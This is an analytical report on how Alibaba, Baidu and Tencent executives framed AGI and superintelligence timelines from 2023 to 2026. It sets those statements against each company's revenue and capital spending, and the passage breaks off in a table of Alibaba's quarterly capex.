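# Alibaba's superintelligence roadmap and the longer horizons of Baidu and Tencent, 2023 to 2026

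## The three companies and the terms of the debate

The Chinese internet companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are among the country's best known. Alibaba grew out of online shopping, Baidu out of web search, and Tencent out of messaging and games. Each now trains its own large AI models and sells computing power to other businesses, but their leaders have described AI's future very differently. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, set out three stages leading to artificial superintelligence and linked them to a plan to invest 380 billion yuan in infrastructure. Robin Li of Baidu had said in May 2024 that human-level AI was more than ten years away. Tencent's leaders spoke of a long race and saw no need to hurry.

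Alibaba has a superintelligence roadmap and Tencent's leaders are in less of a hurry, but Tencent spent more in the third quarter of 2026. It spent 81.4 billion yuan on servers, data centres and other long-lived assets, according to its results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026) reported that Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan (about 7.5 billion dollars) in the same three months. Understanding the difference requires some knowledge of how each company earns its money and what a speaker commits to by using a word like "superintelligence".

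### Models, tokens and capital expenditure

All three companies build foundation models, large models trained on broad data that can support many products. Alibaba's family of models is Qwen, Baidu's is Ernie (Wenxin in Chinese), and Tencent's is Hunyuan, now shortened to Hy. Because one model can power a chatbot, a search engine and an office tool, a company has to decide how to divide its spending between the model and the products. An application-first strategy gives products priority, in money and attention, over the race to build the strongest model.

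Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones, and cloud companies charge for models by the token. An agent, which is a model that carries out a task over several steps using software tools, uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it may reread its instructions, files and earlier work at each step. Tencent reported in November 2026 that more than ten million people a day use WorkBuddy, its office agent, and that together they consume over 100 trillion tokens daily. That is about ten million tokens per person per day, the length of dozens of novels. Every token takes computing power, so a popular AI product can lose more money as people use it more. Alibaba gave the rising cost of running its Qwen app as one reason for the widening loss in its AI unit, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

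Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly servers, chips and data centres. Tencent's definition also includes land-use rights, office campuses and intellectual property other than media content, so not all of its 81.4 billion yuan went on AI. Capex also leaves out some AI spending, since researchers' salaries normally count as research and development. Higher capex does not always mean proportionally more machines, because prices and the timing of purchases also affect the figure. In its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), Alibaba reported capex of 67.7 billion yuan, 75 per cent more than a year before, and attributed the rise partly to more expensive chip components and the timing of its purchases.

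Capex also reduces profit with a delay, because a company spreads the cost of a server over its years of use as depreciation. Tencent's capex in the September quarter of 2026 was more than six times that of a year earlier, while its depreciation of property and equipment rose by only about 64 per cent. Most of the cost of that quarter's purchases will appear in later results.

### What each company sells

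Alibaba owns the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall, where merchants pay it for advertising and commissions, along with a fast-delivery business and overseas sites such as AliExpress. Shopping earns most of its profit. In the September quarter of 2026 the e-commerce group made 38.9 billion yuan in adjusted EBITA, a measure of operating profit before share-based pay, amortisation and some one-off costs, as 陈 reported. Losses elsewhere reduced the company's total to 32.6 billion. Growth comes from cloud computing, where 饶 put revenue at 61.0 billion yuan, up 53 per cent on the year, and profit at 8.8 billion. The unit that holds the AI laboratories and the Qwen app lost 10.5 billion. Alibaba calls its approach "full-stack", meaning that it owns every layer from chip to app. Its subsidiary T-Head designs the Zhenwu AI chips and had shipped 470,000 of them by February 2026, more than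 60 per cent for outside customers of Alibaba Cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. In August 2026 the company released Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for anyone to download. It released Qwen4-Max in September.

Baidu took in 30.8 billion yuan in the September quarter, about a ninth of Alibaba's revenue, and roughly 6.0 billion of that came from its video-streaming subsidiary iQiyi, according to 东方财富网's *百度三季度营收约308亿元* (2026). Search advertising, which built the company and its profits, is shrinking. Advertising revenue fell 22 per cent in a year to 11.9 billion yuan, and the Baidu app lost about 104 million of its 708 million monthly users over the same period, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). Growth comes from AI cloud infrastructure, where revenue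 rose 94 per cent to 8.2 billion yuan, and chief financial officer He Haijian said that this business also contributes more and more to profit. In November Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, a model with 280 billion parameters. It sells other companies access to models through its Qianfan platform, its subsidiary Kunlunxin designs the Kunlun AI chips, and its Apollo Go self-driving taxis had reached 30 cities by October, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

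Tencent owns WeChat (Weixin in China), the messaging and payment app with 1.45 billion monthly users, and publishes some of the country's most popular games. Its revenue in the September quarter of 2026 was 207.3 billion yuan, including 66.5 billion from games, 43.0 billion from advertising, and 63.7 billion from financial and business services, which include payments, consumer loans and cloud. Gross profit, or revenue less direct costs, was 115.9 billion yuan, and more than half came from the segment that includes games and social networks. In its 2025 annual results Tencent credited its "highly resilient and cash-generative core businesses" with funding its growing investment in AI. The company released the Hy4 model in November 2026 and said that it had given more computing power to selling model access and renting out GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. That helped cloud revenue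 grow by 35 per cent. Tencent looks weaker than Alibaba in chips of its own. It unveiled an AI chip called Zixiao in 2021, but the products it highlighted for the September quarter include no chip.

The companies' AI figures measure different things and cannot be compared directly. Baidu reports 13.2 billion yuan of AI revenue, 53 per cent of its business outside iQiyi. This includes 2.4 billion from marketing services that use agents and digital presenters, and Baidu's totals add up only if it also counts this money as advertising revenue. Alibaba reports 17.9 billion yuan from AI-related products within its cloud business, which does not include the Qwen app. Tencent reports how much its new AI products, including the Hy models, WorkBuddy and the chatbot Yuanbao, cost it in profit. Its adjusted operating profit for the quarter was 68.1 billion yuan, and would have been 83.3 billion without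 them. The difference of 15.2 billion yuan is larger than the loss in Alibaba's AI unit, although the two companies include different things in these figures.

All three companies use their older businesses to fund newer ones. Alibaba's shopping profit fell only 1 per cent year on year in the June quarter, and Tencent's domestic games business is still growing. Baidu is the most constrained, because its AI business must make up for falling advertising revenue as well as grow.

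### The speakers

Chinese and English sources often use different names for the same person. Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) has been Alibaba's chief executive since September 2023. Robin Li (Li Yanhong) co-founded Baidu in 2000 and is its chairman and chief executive.

Several people speak for Tencent. Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), a co-founder, is chairman and chief executive. Martin Lau (Liu Chiping), the president, regularly takes analysts' questions on earnings calls. On a November 2025 call, he said the company had enough GPUs for its internal needs (Wallstreetcn, 2025). Dowson Tong (Tang Daosheng) runs the cloud and business-services group. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who came to Tencent from OpenAI, became its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Another AI researcher, who has worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has the same romanized name but different Chinese characters.

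The six have different jobs, which affects what they talk about. As founders, Li and Ma can talk in terms of decades, while Lau has to defend a budget to shareholders, Tong has cloud services to sell, and Yao has a model to improve. A remark by Tong about customers and one by Yao about research therefore don't necessarily express a single Tencent position.

### How to read a timeline claim

A timeline claim is a public statement about when human-level or superhuman AI will arrive, even if it gives no date. Analyzing one means asking how the speaker defines the goal, what date or conditions, if any, they attach, who the audience is, and how much money the company has committed.

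The main difficulty in this debate is that speakers define its terms differently. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with general cognitive ability at about the human level. "Human level" may refer to an average adult or to the best specialist in every field, and it may or may not include physical work, so a system could meet one speaker's definition years before it meets another's. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that surpasses humans. In Wu's usage, ASI can also improve itself through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the training of its own successors in repeated rounds. Two executives who give different dates may therefore disagree about the pace of progress, or they may be predicting different events.

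Some claims give a year, some a range, and some only an order of events. A roadmap made of stages can give the order without any dates. On a smaller scale, Tencent (2026) presented its Hy3 model as a stepping stone to "state-of-the-art capabilities in the future", a forecast with no date by which it could be proved wrong. Company leaders can be precise when they choose. In November 2026 Wu repeated a target for Alibaba Cloud of more than 100 billion dollars in revenue from outside customers by 2030, at a profit margin of 20 per cent. That target can be checked against the accounts for that year.

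The conditions attached to a statement in a speech are easily lost in a headline. On the same earnings call Wu forecast that cloud revenue would grow by 30 to 45 per cent the following year, and based that range on new export controls on computing power and an uncertain supply chain. Repeating the figure without the reasons makes it sound like a promise. So does repeating a forecast of AGI without saying that it assumes enough chips, enough electricity or a research advance that nobody has yet made.

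Most of these statements also serve a commercial purpose, so the audience matters. Investors on an earnings call want to hear that spending will pay off. Customers at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's yearly event in Hangzhou, may buy the computing power that advanced AI would need, so a bold forecast there is also a sales pitch. Officials have industrial goals to meet and may take a forecast as a pledge to help. A cautious forecast can be just as useful, particularly to a company that wants attention on the applications it already sells. A speaker with these motives may still be sincere, but a view repeated to investors, customers and officials is better evidence of a settled belief than a line from one keynote.

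A company's spending is better evidence of when it expects AGI than its statements are, because spending commits money and a pledge such as Alibaba's 380 billion yuan can be compared with later accounts. But servers earn revenue on almost any view of AGI. A company that expected human-level AI in 2050 could sensibly buy the same machines as one that expected it in 2030, if customers wanted to rent them. Heavy capital spending therefore suggests that a company expects AGI soon only to the extent that ordinary demand cannot explain it.

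In May 2024 Li said AGI was more than ten years away, which means after May 2034. The forecast has no upper limit, so it would be consistent with AGI arriving in 2035, in 2090 or never. It could be proved wrong early if a system met Li's definition before May 2034, but nobody can confirm it until that month has passed. By December 2026 about two and a half of the ten years had gone. Stronger models released in the meantime count against the forecast only so far as they meet Li's standard, and people with a looser definition of AGI may declare it wrong long before those who share Li's would agree. Readers can already check whether Li kept repeating the forecast and whether Baidu's spending was consistent with it.

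## 2023 to 2024: Baidu puts AGI more than ten years away and Tencent declines to hurry

Robin Li had been making most of his case for well over a year before he gave a timeline for AGI in Paris in May 2024. It began with the claim that inventors need constant feedback from the market. Li called this "feedback-driven innovation" in a speech at Baidu Create 2022, the company's developer conference. Wang and Yu (2023) translated the speech in *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence*.

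Li gave the example of a blind person turning a scrambled Rubik's cube once a second. He said the person would need 137 billion years to solve it alone, but only two and a half minutes if told after each turn whether the cube was closer to being solved. The first figure is about ten times too small, probably because of a slip in the speech or the translation. A cube has some 43 quintillion arrangements, and trying them all at one a second would take about 1.4 trillion years. The error doesn't affect Li's argument, because feedback would still cut the search to about 150 turns.

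Li concluded from this that a company has to put products on the market to learn. He said technology has no roadmap, "only a compass". Baidu had spent ten years tuning its Kunlun chips for its own search engine, which answers billions of queries a day. It published the number of Apollo Go taxi orders every quarter because more rides meant more feedback. Li also said that Baidu worked on chips, the software framework for training models, the models themselves, and applications, so that lessons from one could improve the others.

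The cube is a weaker analogy for AGI than for search. The helper can say "closer" only because they know what a solved cube looks like. Baidu's users can tell the company whether an answer was useful, but not whether the latest change to Ernie brought it closer to human-level intelligence. Their feedback therefore steers the company towards products people want, but not necessarily towards AGI. The argument is still a strong reason to launch early, and Baidu acted on it.

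### Too many models, too few applications

Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, before any other large Chinese technology company had one. Chinese internet users mocked it, and MIT Technology Review called it "unbearably mediocre", according to Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of "huge pain" ahead as AI advances*. The government approved a public release in August. By November Ernie Bot had 45 million users. Baidu had also released Ernie 4.0, which it described as equal to OpenAI's GPT-4, and had begun charging 59.9 yuan a month for a subscription.

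Li complained that month that China had too many models. At the X-Lake Forum in Shenzhen, he said that companies and institutions had launched 238 of them by October, up from 79 in June, while the public could name hardly any successful AI application. He called building foundation models over and over "a huge waste of social resources", as translated in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models*. (Alibaba, a competitor of Baidu, owns the newspaper.) He said China needed a million "AI-native" applications rather than a hundred big models. An AI-native application, as he used the term, could not exist without the new models, much as WeChat could not have existed without the smartphone.

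Li compared foundation models to operating systems and said developers need only a few to build on, as Confino (2023) reported in *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*. He also said companies and cities were hoarding advanced chips and building computing centres to train models from scratch. Most of these models, he argued, would be too small to show "emergent abilities", which are skills that appear only once a model and its training data reach a certain size. The South China Morning Post reported that most downloadable Chinese models had 6 to 13 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the model behind ChatGPT. Li wanted the government to support demand instead, by encouraging companies to use existing large models.

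This is a reasonable complaint about small, near-identical models at a time when chips were scarce, but it also suited Baidu. Li said in the same speech that customers called Ernie's API more often than those of the other 200 or so models combined. If officials moved their support from building models to using them, the companies that already sold a popular model would gain most. Li did not suggest that Baidu should stop training its own models.

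TMTPost's *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S* describes Li returning to the theme in a speech in Beijing in December 2023 and at a developers' conference in Shenzhen in April 2024, where he criticized open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He argued that they look cheap, but a customer who runs one alone has to pay for machines that sit idle much of the time, while a commercial provider spreads the cost over many customers. Alibaba had made its own model open source, so he was also attacking a rival's strategy.

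In July 2024, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Li mocked an industry that promised shocking announcements one day and epic updates the next. "But where are the practical applications?" he asked, as Chen reported in *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*. His own examples were modest. A model could handle a parcel order in 19 seconds instead of three minutes, and AI was writing about 30 per cent of Baidu's code, according to Liu (2024) in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*. He said he preferred "super capable" applications that do something difficult well to "super apps" measured only by daily users.

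### The forecast in Paris

Li made the AGI forecast on 22 May 2024 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, in a conversation with Maurice Lévy, chairman of the advertising group Publicis. Elon Musk had said earlier that year that AGI would probably exist by 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had placed it in the "reasonably close-ish future". Li told the audience that people were talking about AGI arriving in two years or five. "I think [it] is more than 10 years away," he said, according to NBC Bay Area.

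Li defined AGI as a computer that "can be as smart as a human", or sometimes smarter, and added that people would want an AI as smart as a human. He thought even this was more than ten years away. The NBC Bay Area report opened with the statement that Li had placed AI "smarter than humans" more than ten years away, so readers who know only that line will think he meant something close to superintelligence.

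His reasons were that the most powerful models of the day were far from human intelligence and that nobody knew how to get there. "How do you achieve that level of intelligence?" he asked. "We don't know."

Li wanted AGI sooner than he predicted it would arrive, so his forecast was not wishful thinking. He said he feared that AI was improving too slowly. Other people were shocked at the speed of the past two years, he said, "but to me it's still not fast enough". He told the audience that a country's output is the productivity of each person multiplied by the population, and that with AGI a country the size of France could have the productivity of eight billion people, Yicai Global reported. He thought that AI as good as humans could "solve the population problem".

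The rest of the talk was about products. Li said Americans and Europeans were competing to build the most powerful model, while Chinese companies took "more of an application-driven approach" (Fan, 2024, *Baidu CEO talks AI at 2024 VivaTech*). He was more curious about applications that could make full use of existing models than about the release of GPT-5. He also repeated the feedback argument that work on applications improves the underlying models.

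But he admitted that the applications had not arrived either. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok each had between a few hundred million and a billion daily users, and no AI product in China, the United States or Europe had come close. Li did not know whether the first to reach 100 million a day would be a chatbot, an assistant inside other software or something that nobody had thought of. "We just don't know that yet," he said. He was equally unsure of the route to AGI, but by his account of invention, customers can tell a company when it is getting closer to a successful application.

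In the week of the talk, Baidu made two of its Ernie models free as Chinese companies undercut one another's prices. A company that charges nothing for a model has to make money from what customers do with it or from renting them computers. Li's preference for applications suited a market in which model prices were falling toward zero.

### A high ceiling and a bubble

A talk Li gave to Baidu employees later in 2024 suggests that he was interested in models as well as applications. The Chinese outlet Sina Technology obtained the text in September, and Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) sets it out at length in English. Li disagreed with people in the industry who believed that all the leading models had become about equally good. He said developers guess what the public tests will ask and train their models for those questions,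 so the scores are close even though the models still differ a great deal in use. He did not allow Baidu's engineers to compete for places in the rankings.

He also said the ceiling for large models was very high and the industry was still very far from it. Whoever kept investing "for several years or even more than a decade" would pull ahead, and the differences between models would grow. He was less clear about the value of a lead. He first dismissed the importance of being 12 months ahead or 18 months behind, then said that a company that always stayed 12 to 18 months ahead would be invincible, and that even a constant six-month lead might bring 70 per cent of the market.

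Li's speech also contained something like a roadmap, in which large models would pass through three stages. In the "copilot" stage, AI assists people, who check its work before anyone uses it. Agents come next, with some autonomy and the ability to use tools, reflect on their work and improve themselves. The last stage is the "AI Worker", which does mental and physical work as a person does and can finish all kinds of jobs independently. Li did not use the term AGI or give dates. His AI Worker is easier to test for than "as smart as a human", but also more demanding because it includes physical labour. Li called agents the most important direction for large models, a view that few other companies shared at the time.

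In October he told a Harvard Business Review conference that an "inevitable bubble" in AI would leave about one per cent of the companies standing. Slashdot's *AI 'Bubble' Will Burst 99% of Players, Says Baidu CEO* also quoted him as saying that the problem of chatbots inventing false answers had "pretty much been solved" within 18 months. TechSpot reported that he compared the moment with the dot-com crash around 2000 and thought the AI market of 2024 was quieter and healthier than before. He also expected employment to change greatly over the next 10 to 30 years.

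Li sounded more cheerful a month later. On 12 November, at Baidu World, the company's annual technology conference, he said the excitement about large models was more than a passing trend. He thought the foundation models' capabilities were in place and now expected applications to shine, according to Yicai Global's *This Round of AI LLM Boom Is Not a Bubble*. Software was calling Ernie 1.5 billion times a day, up from 200 million six months earlier. The growth exceeded Li's expectations, as he had told his executives in the spring that a tenfold increase in a year would count as success.

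Li's October and November remarks conflict less than the headlines suggest. The dot-com crash destroyed many companies but the internet survived, and Li had built Baidu through that crash. On 12 November, in a round-table conversation with two technology journalists, he compared AI to a new industrial revolution. He said it would not be over in three to five years or produce a super app in one or two, but would rebuild the whole of society over thirty to fifty years. Yfchuhai reported the remarks in Chinese, in a commentary very friendly to Baidu.

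### What the ten-year claim rests on

Li's two reasons do not justify a minimum of ten years. If nobody knows how to reach human-level intelligence, the missing idea could come next year or in half a century. To rule out the next decade, Li needed to estimate how far the models had to go and how fast they were improving. He gave neither estimate, only an impatient remark that progress was "too slow". In February 2025 he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that "innovation cannot be planned", which is a good argument against any forecast, including his own.

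Li had also described a possible route to AGI himself in November 2023, when he argued against small models on the grounds that new abilities appear only when models and their training data are large enough. People who expected AGI within a few years used much the same observation to argue that still larger models would gain still more abilities. Li may have thought that these gains would stop before models reached human level, but he did not say so in Paris.

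In the speech about feedback, Li also predicted that intelligent traffic systems would end the need for traffic restrictions in China's biggest cities before 2027 and largely solve congestion before 2032. Baidu was selling such a system, which he could expect officials to buy, and 63 cities had installed it. He put AGI, where OpenAI led, more than ten years away. He may have been sincere in both forecasts, and two cases are too few to prove that he chose dates to suit Baidu, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating his ten-year figure as a neutral estimate.

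The forecast is easier to defend on the AI Worker standard than on the one he gave in Paris. An AI that can do nearly every job, including physical ones, needs robots, factories to build them and employers willing to change how they work, and those things take years even after the intelligence exists. His range of 10 to 30 years for the effect on employment fits that reading. On the Paris standard, "as smart as a human", a system would not need a body, and there is little support for a ten-year minimum. By December 2026, the year Musk had predicted was almost over, and whether he was wrong depends just as much on the standard.

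Li's preference for applications does not depend on his AGI forecast. By November 2023, half a year before the Paris talk, he had argued that models earn nothing until someone uses them, that a few good ones are enough, that duplicates use up scarce chips, and that users help improve the technology. None of these reasons involves AGI, and all four would hold if it were five years away. The last would be even stronger, because a company persuaded by it would want as many users as possible before AGI arrived.

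A distant AGI doesn't oblige anyone to build applications either, since a company that expects it in 2040 could sensibly spend the time on basic research. The forecast does help Li's "applications first" strategy in one respect. If a far better system were two years off, a company might hesitate to build customer-service tools on a model that would soon be obsolete. More than ten years leaves time for the tools to pay for themselves. Li would have had good grounds for the strategy without the forecast, though, and he was still pressing for the spread of AI through society when Campbell (2026) interviewed him for *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*.

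### Tencent takes its time

Tencent had no chatbot to show when Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. Six days later, an analyst on Tencent's results call asked about the global AI race, and an executive replied that "we will try to do it right rather than do it in a ...". He called AI "a long-term game" and said the first release would be one of many. The machine-made transcript of the call does not name him, but the South China Morning Post's *Tencent eyes its own ChatGPT-style service for super app WeChat* identified him as Martin Lau. Lau also told a media briefing that Tencent's chatbot was at a very early stage of development, according to KrASIA's *Tencent taps AI technology amid first annual revenue drop*.

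Lau gave a business reason for his patience. People mostly use Tencent's services to interact with other people, by chatting with friends or playing games against one another. A generative model can improve such services but cannot easily replace them. Search is different, he said, because the user interacts with a machine. A chatbot was therefore an opportunity that Tencent could develop over time, "not a business threat that we have to tackle immediately". Lau did not name Baidu on the call, but his point about search applied to it. A chatbot that answers questions competes directly with a search engine, so Baidu needed one quickly, even a mediocre one.

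Tencent also had a way to make up for a late start. Lau said that if it built a good chatbot, it could add the chatbot to WeChat and QQ, its older messaging service, and reach their users immediately. Baidu had a large search audience, but people did not use its search engine to talk to each other throughout the day.

Tencent was cutting costs at the time. It had just reported its first fall in annual revenue, and its capital expenditure in the last quarter of 2022 was 5.7 billion yuan, 52 per cent less than a year earlier and about a fourteenth of what it would spend in the third quarter of 2026. Another analyst asked whether large models would end the cost-cutting. An executive replied that training a model was a fixed cost. Microsoft had spoken of several hundred million dollars, which the executive said was sizable for Tencent but would not dramatically affect its margins. Unlike the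 subsidies that Chinese internet companies used to hand out, the executive added, the cost would not grow with every new user. This last expectation proved wrong when agents arrived, because their running costs rise with use.

### Ma's light bulb

Pony Ma expressed the same attitude in grander terms at the shareholder meeting in mid-May 2023. Tencent published no transcript that the press could quote, and the remarks reached the public through the Chinese news site The Paper, which relied on people who had heard them. The English versions differ. In *Pony Ma*, Li Dan (2023) reports the chairman as saying that Tencent had first taken AI for a once-in-a-decade opportunity for the internet industry, and then came to see it as one "that only comes every few hundred years", like the industrial revolution that brought electricity. Deng and Jiang's *China's Big Tech bosses take different business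 approaches towards generative AI* has "once-in-a-century". Li Dan's version is closer to the Chinese wording in AASTOCKS's *騰訊(00700.HK)馬化騰:集團埋頭研發AI但不急於完成*, which is 幾百年不遇, "not met with in several hundred years".

Ma said that over a long period it did not matter much whether someone brought out the light bulb a month earlier. Solid work on algorithms, computing power and data was more important, and above all finding real uses. He said Tencent was also working hard on AI but was in no hurry to show unfinished products. Many companies were "too hasty", he said, and seemed to want to lift their share prices. He also advised companies to concentrate on their strengths and not waste energy on fields where others were more expert.

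Deng and Jiang discuss these remarks alongside Baidu and Alibaba, which were then releasing new products quickly. Alibaba was still led by its previous chief executive, Daniel Zhang. Ma did not name the companies he meant, but few large Chinese companies fitted his description better than these two.

Tencent's delay was longer than a month. The company registered its Hunyuan model in September 2023, six months after Baidu showed Ernie Bot. Whether half a year matters depends on whether an early lead grows. Li's theory of feedback implies that it does, because the company with the most users learns fastest, and his remark about six months and 70 per cent of the market rests on the same assumption. Ma's light bulb comparison implies that it does not, because the technology will go on developing for so long that everyone has time to catch up. Both men compared AI with the industrial revolution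 and wanted to see applications, but Li would have released a half-finished chatbot and learned from the complaints, while Ma would have kept it in the laboratory.

In the preface to a company report on social value, also in 2023, Ma wrote that AI might raise human well-being to a new level but could also inflict "huge pain" through radical change. Tencent chose to be quiet about its AI work, but Lau told analysts in May that the company was scaling up the training of its model and that several product teams were already planning features around it.

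### Catching up, with no date for AGI

In January 2024, Ma told Tencent's annual staff meeting in Shenzhen that the company could "finally follow the pace of the first-tier companies" in AI. Tencent was not the most advanced, he said, but "at least we are not too behind". Reuters' *Tencent chief says gaming business under threat, catching up in AI* took the quotes from the Chinese outlet Jiemian and confirmed them with a person who knew the speech. By saying "finally", Ma admitted that Tencent had been behind in 2023, which gave it good reason to tell shareholders that being first was unimportant. Lau's explanation about chatting and search was also a real reason for patience, since it follows from what Tencent sells.

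Most of the speech was about problems outside AI. Tencent's new games had disappointed while competitors produced hits, and Ma said the company had been left feeling it had achieved nothing. On AI, he wanted staff to prioritize building Hunyuan into existing businesses to make them more efficient over quickly turning it into separate products.

No Tencent leader appears to have given a date for AGI in 2023 or 2024. Ma spoke of centuries when he described the importance of AI, and Lau spoke of a long game when he described the work. Neither remark was a forecast like Li's ten years, and someone who expected AGI in 2028 could have said everything Lau said on the March call. Tencent's caution concerned the pace of its releases and the quality of its products.

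The closest thing to a dated prediction was about applications. At that same staff meeting, Ma said he did not expect "a massive, AI-native application" to appear within one or two years, or before January 2026 at the latest. Li, who had been calling for such applications since 2023, also predicted in November 2024 that no super app would emerge within a year or two.

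## February 2025: Alibaba makes AGI its first goal and pledges 380 billion yuan

On 20 February 2025, about nine months after Li's forecast in Paris, Eddie Wu said in a long spoken answer to a stock analyst that AGI was Alibaba's first goal, though he did not say when he expected to reach it. Four days later, the company announced in a short notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. AGI does not appear in the notice.

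### An answer to a question about the budget

In his opening remarks, Wu promised to spend more on cloud and AI infrastructure in the next three years than in the past decade. Alicia Yap, an analyst at Citigroup, had noticed that Alibaba's capital spending had almost doubled in one quarter, to about 31 billion yuan, and she asked whether he had a budget to share. According to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025), Wu explained his view of AI before he discussed the money. "Our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI," he said through an interpreter. He argued that people could already use AI to search and to create content because models had become more intelligent, and that still more intelligent models would have further uses.

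Wu defined AGI as AI that can do more than 80 per cent of what humans can do. In Chinese, he called this the "standard definition", but he named no source, and researchers have not agreed on one. The interpreter added a reference to unnamed "studies" that Wu had not mentioned, and PYMNTS's *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Spending in Pursuit of AGI* repeated it. Wu's threshold sounds lower than Robin Li's "as smart as a human", but it is hard to apply because he did not explain how to count human capabilities or whether, for example, walking counts as much as proving a theorem.

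He then said that about half of the world's GDP goes to pay workers for mental and physical labour. If AGI arrived, he argued, the AI industry would very probably be the largest in the world, and it might influence or replace the half of GDP that now goes to wages. The interpreter left out the claim about the largest industry, but Alibaba (2025) included it in its English summary of the call.

The market could be very large, as Wu argues, but his argument doesn't establish how much of it AI companies would keep. A machine that does a person's work usually sells for less than the person's wages. If AI did all the work now done for pay at a tenth of the cost, its makers would take in about 5 per cent of today's GDP, and their customers would keep the rest of the saving. That would still make AI one of the world's largest industries, so Wu's conclusion may hold, but his figure of 50 per cent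 would not. Most jobs also need a mixture of abilities, so a system with four fifths of human abilities might still need a person beside it in nearly every workplace. Without capable robots, AI companies could not compete for the wages paid for physical work.

### Electricity and the grid

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had just surprised the industry with a strong model that anyone could download for free. Alex Yao of J.P. Morgan suggested that the money in AI had therefore moved from the models to the computing power that runs them, and asked whether computing power was itself becoming a commodity.

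Wu accepted much of this. He said the differences between companies' models, and between open and closed models, were narrowing, and that how anyone would make money from models in future was "not necessarily clear to anybody today". He thought this might change once models could replace large numbers of engineers and scientists. Until then, he said, Alibaba's clearest way of earning money was its cloud, because both open and closed models need somewhere to run. He compared AI to electricity and the cloud to the power grid that carries it. He expected 90 per cent of all tokens to come from cloud networks in future (the interpreter said 95).

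Robin Li had argued in 2024 that open-source models did not save users money, because they had to pay for machines to run them. Alibaba rents out those machines, so Wu's company earned revenue from this spending. A free model from DeepSeek could take customers from Qwen and still bring business to Alibaba Cloud.

The comparison with a grid is generous to Alibaba in two respects. Most places have only one grid, while a Chinese company can choose among several clouds and move its work when prices change. A power line also lasts for decades, but an AI chip can become uncompetitive within a few years. Later in the call Wu admitted that fierce competition would probably keep profit margins in China's cloud market different from those of foreign providers. (He was replying to Ronald Keung of Goldman Sachs, who had pointed out that Alibaba's were far lower.)

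Bloomberg's report, published by Fortune as *Alibaba surges as comeback for Jack Ma’s empire takes hold* (2025), observed that Wu, like many of his peers, had not described a profitable use for AI. That is fair about AGI, but his business case was based on demand for computing power, and he could make it without assuming AGI would ever arrive.

### The terms of the pledge

Wu gave no total on the call, but he told Yap that capex would be roughly equal in each of the three years, varying between quarters because of chip deliveries and the time needed to build data centres. On Monday 24 February, Alibaba announced "plans to invest at least RMB380 billion", or 53 billion dollars, over the next three years "to advance its cloud computing and AI infrastructure".

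Alibaba pledged at least 380 billion yuan, although the heading of the same notice omits "at least". It did not say how it would divide the money between chips, buildings and networks, or between China and other countries. It also gave no start date, so the three years could run from the day of the announcement, from January 2025, or from April 2025, when its next financial year began. It did not define infrastructure, so it is unclear whether rented data centres or the cost of designing its own chips would count.

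Nearly all the rest of the notice is legal wording. Alibaba placed the plan under the "safe harbor" provisions of a 1995 American law, which make it harder for investors to sue over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company has warned them of the risks. It listed competition and geopolitical tensions among those risks and said it had no obligation to update its statements unless the law required it. Such language is routine and does not suggest that Alibaba expected to fail, but it means the pledge is a statement of intention. If the company changed its mind, shareholders could not simply demand that it invest the money.

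The stock exchange notice does not include the comparison with the past decade that Wu had made on the call. AFP attributed it to a company statement on the 24th, in a report published as Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (2025). *Alibaba Vows Investment in Cloud and AI Infrastructure* (Li Dan, 2025) cites an estimate by Barclays analysts that the ten-year total was almost 270 billion yuan. On that estimate the claim holds, since the pledge was about 40 per cent larger. It is less striking than it sounds, because Alibaba's cloud business was much smaller for most of those ten years.

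Spread evenly over three years, 380 billion yuan comes to about 31.7 billion a quarter. Li Dan reported that Alibaba's capex in the last three months of 2024 was 31.78 billion yuan, 260 per cent more than a year earlier. The minimum pledge therefore committed Alibaba to keep spending at about the rate it had already reached.

The AGI goal and the pledge also belong to different parts of Wu's plan. In his published remarks (Alibaba, 2025), he named three areas for more investment: infrastructure, foundation models and their applications, and the use of AI in Alibaba's existing businesses. The 380 billion yuan covers infrastructure. Research on more intelligent models falls under the second area, for which Wu promised a substantial increase but gave no figure. Training models takes chips, so the two areas are connected, but the pledge does not show how much Alibaba meant to spend on reaching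 AGI.

A week before the announcement, Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders, which many people took as a sign that the government's crackdown on technology companies was over. Alibaba's shares in Hong Kong rose 14 per cent on the day after the call, before the company had said how much it would invest.

### How much Alibaba has spent

The table shows Alibaba's capex and free cash flow for each quarter since the end of 2024, in billions of yuan. Free cash flow is roughly the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. A negative figure means Alibaba had to draw on savings or raise money from outside.

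| Quarter ending | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 31.8 | 39.0 | – |
| March 2025 | about 23.8 | 3.7 | – |
| June 2025 | 38.7 | −18.8 | 38.7 |
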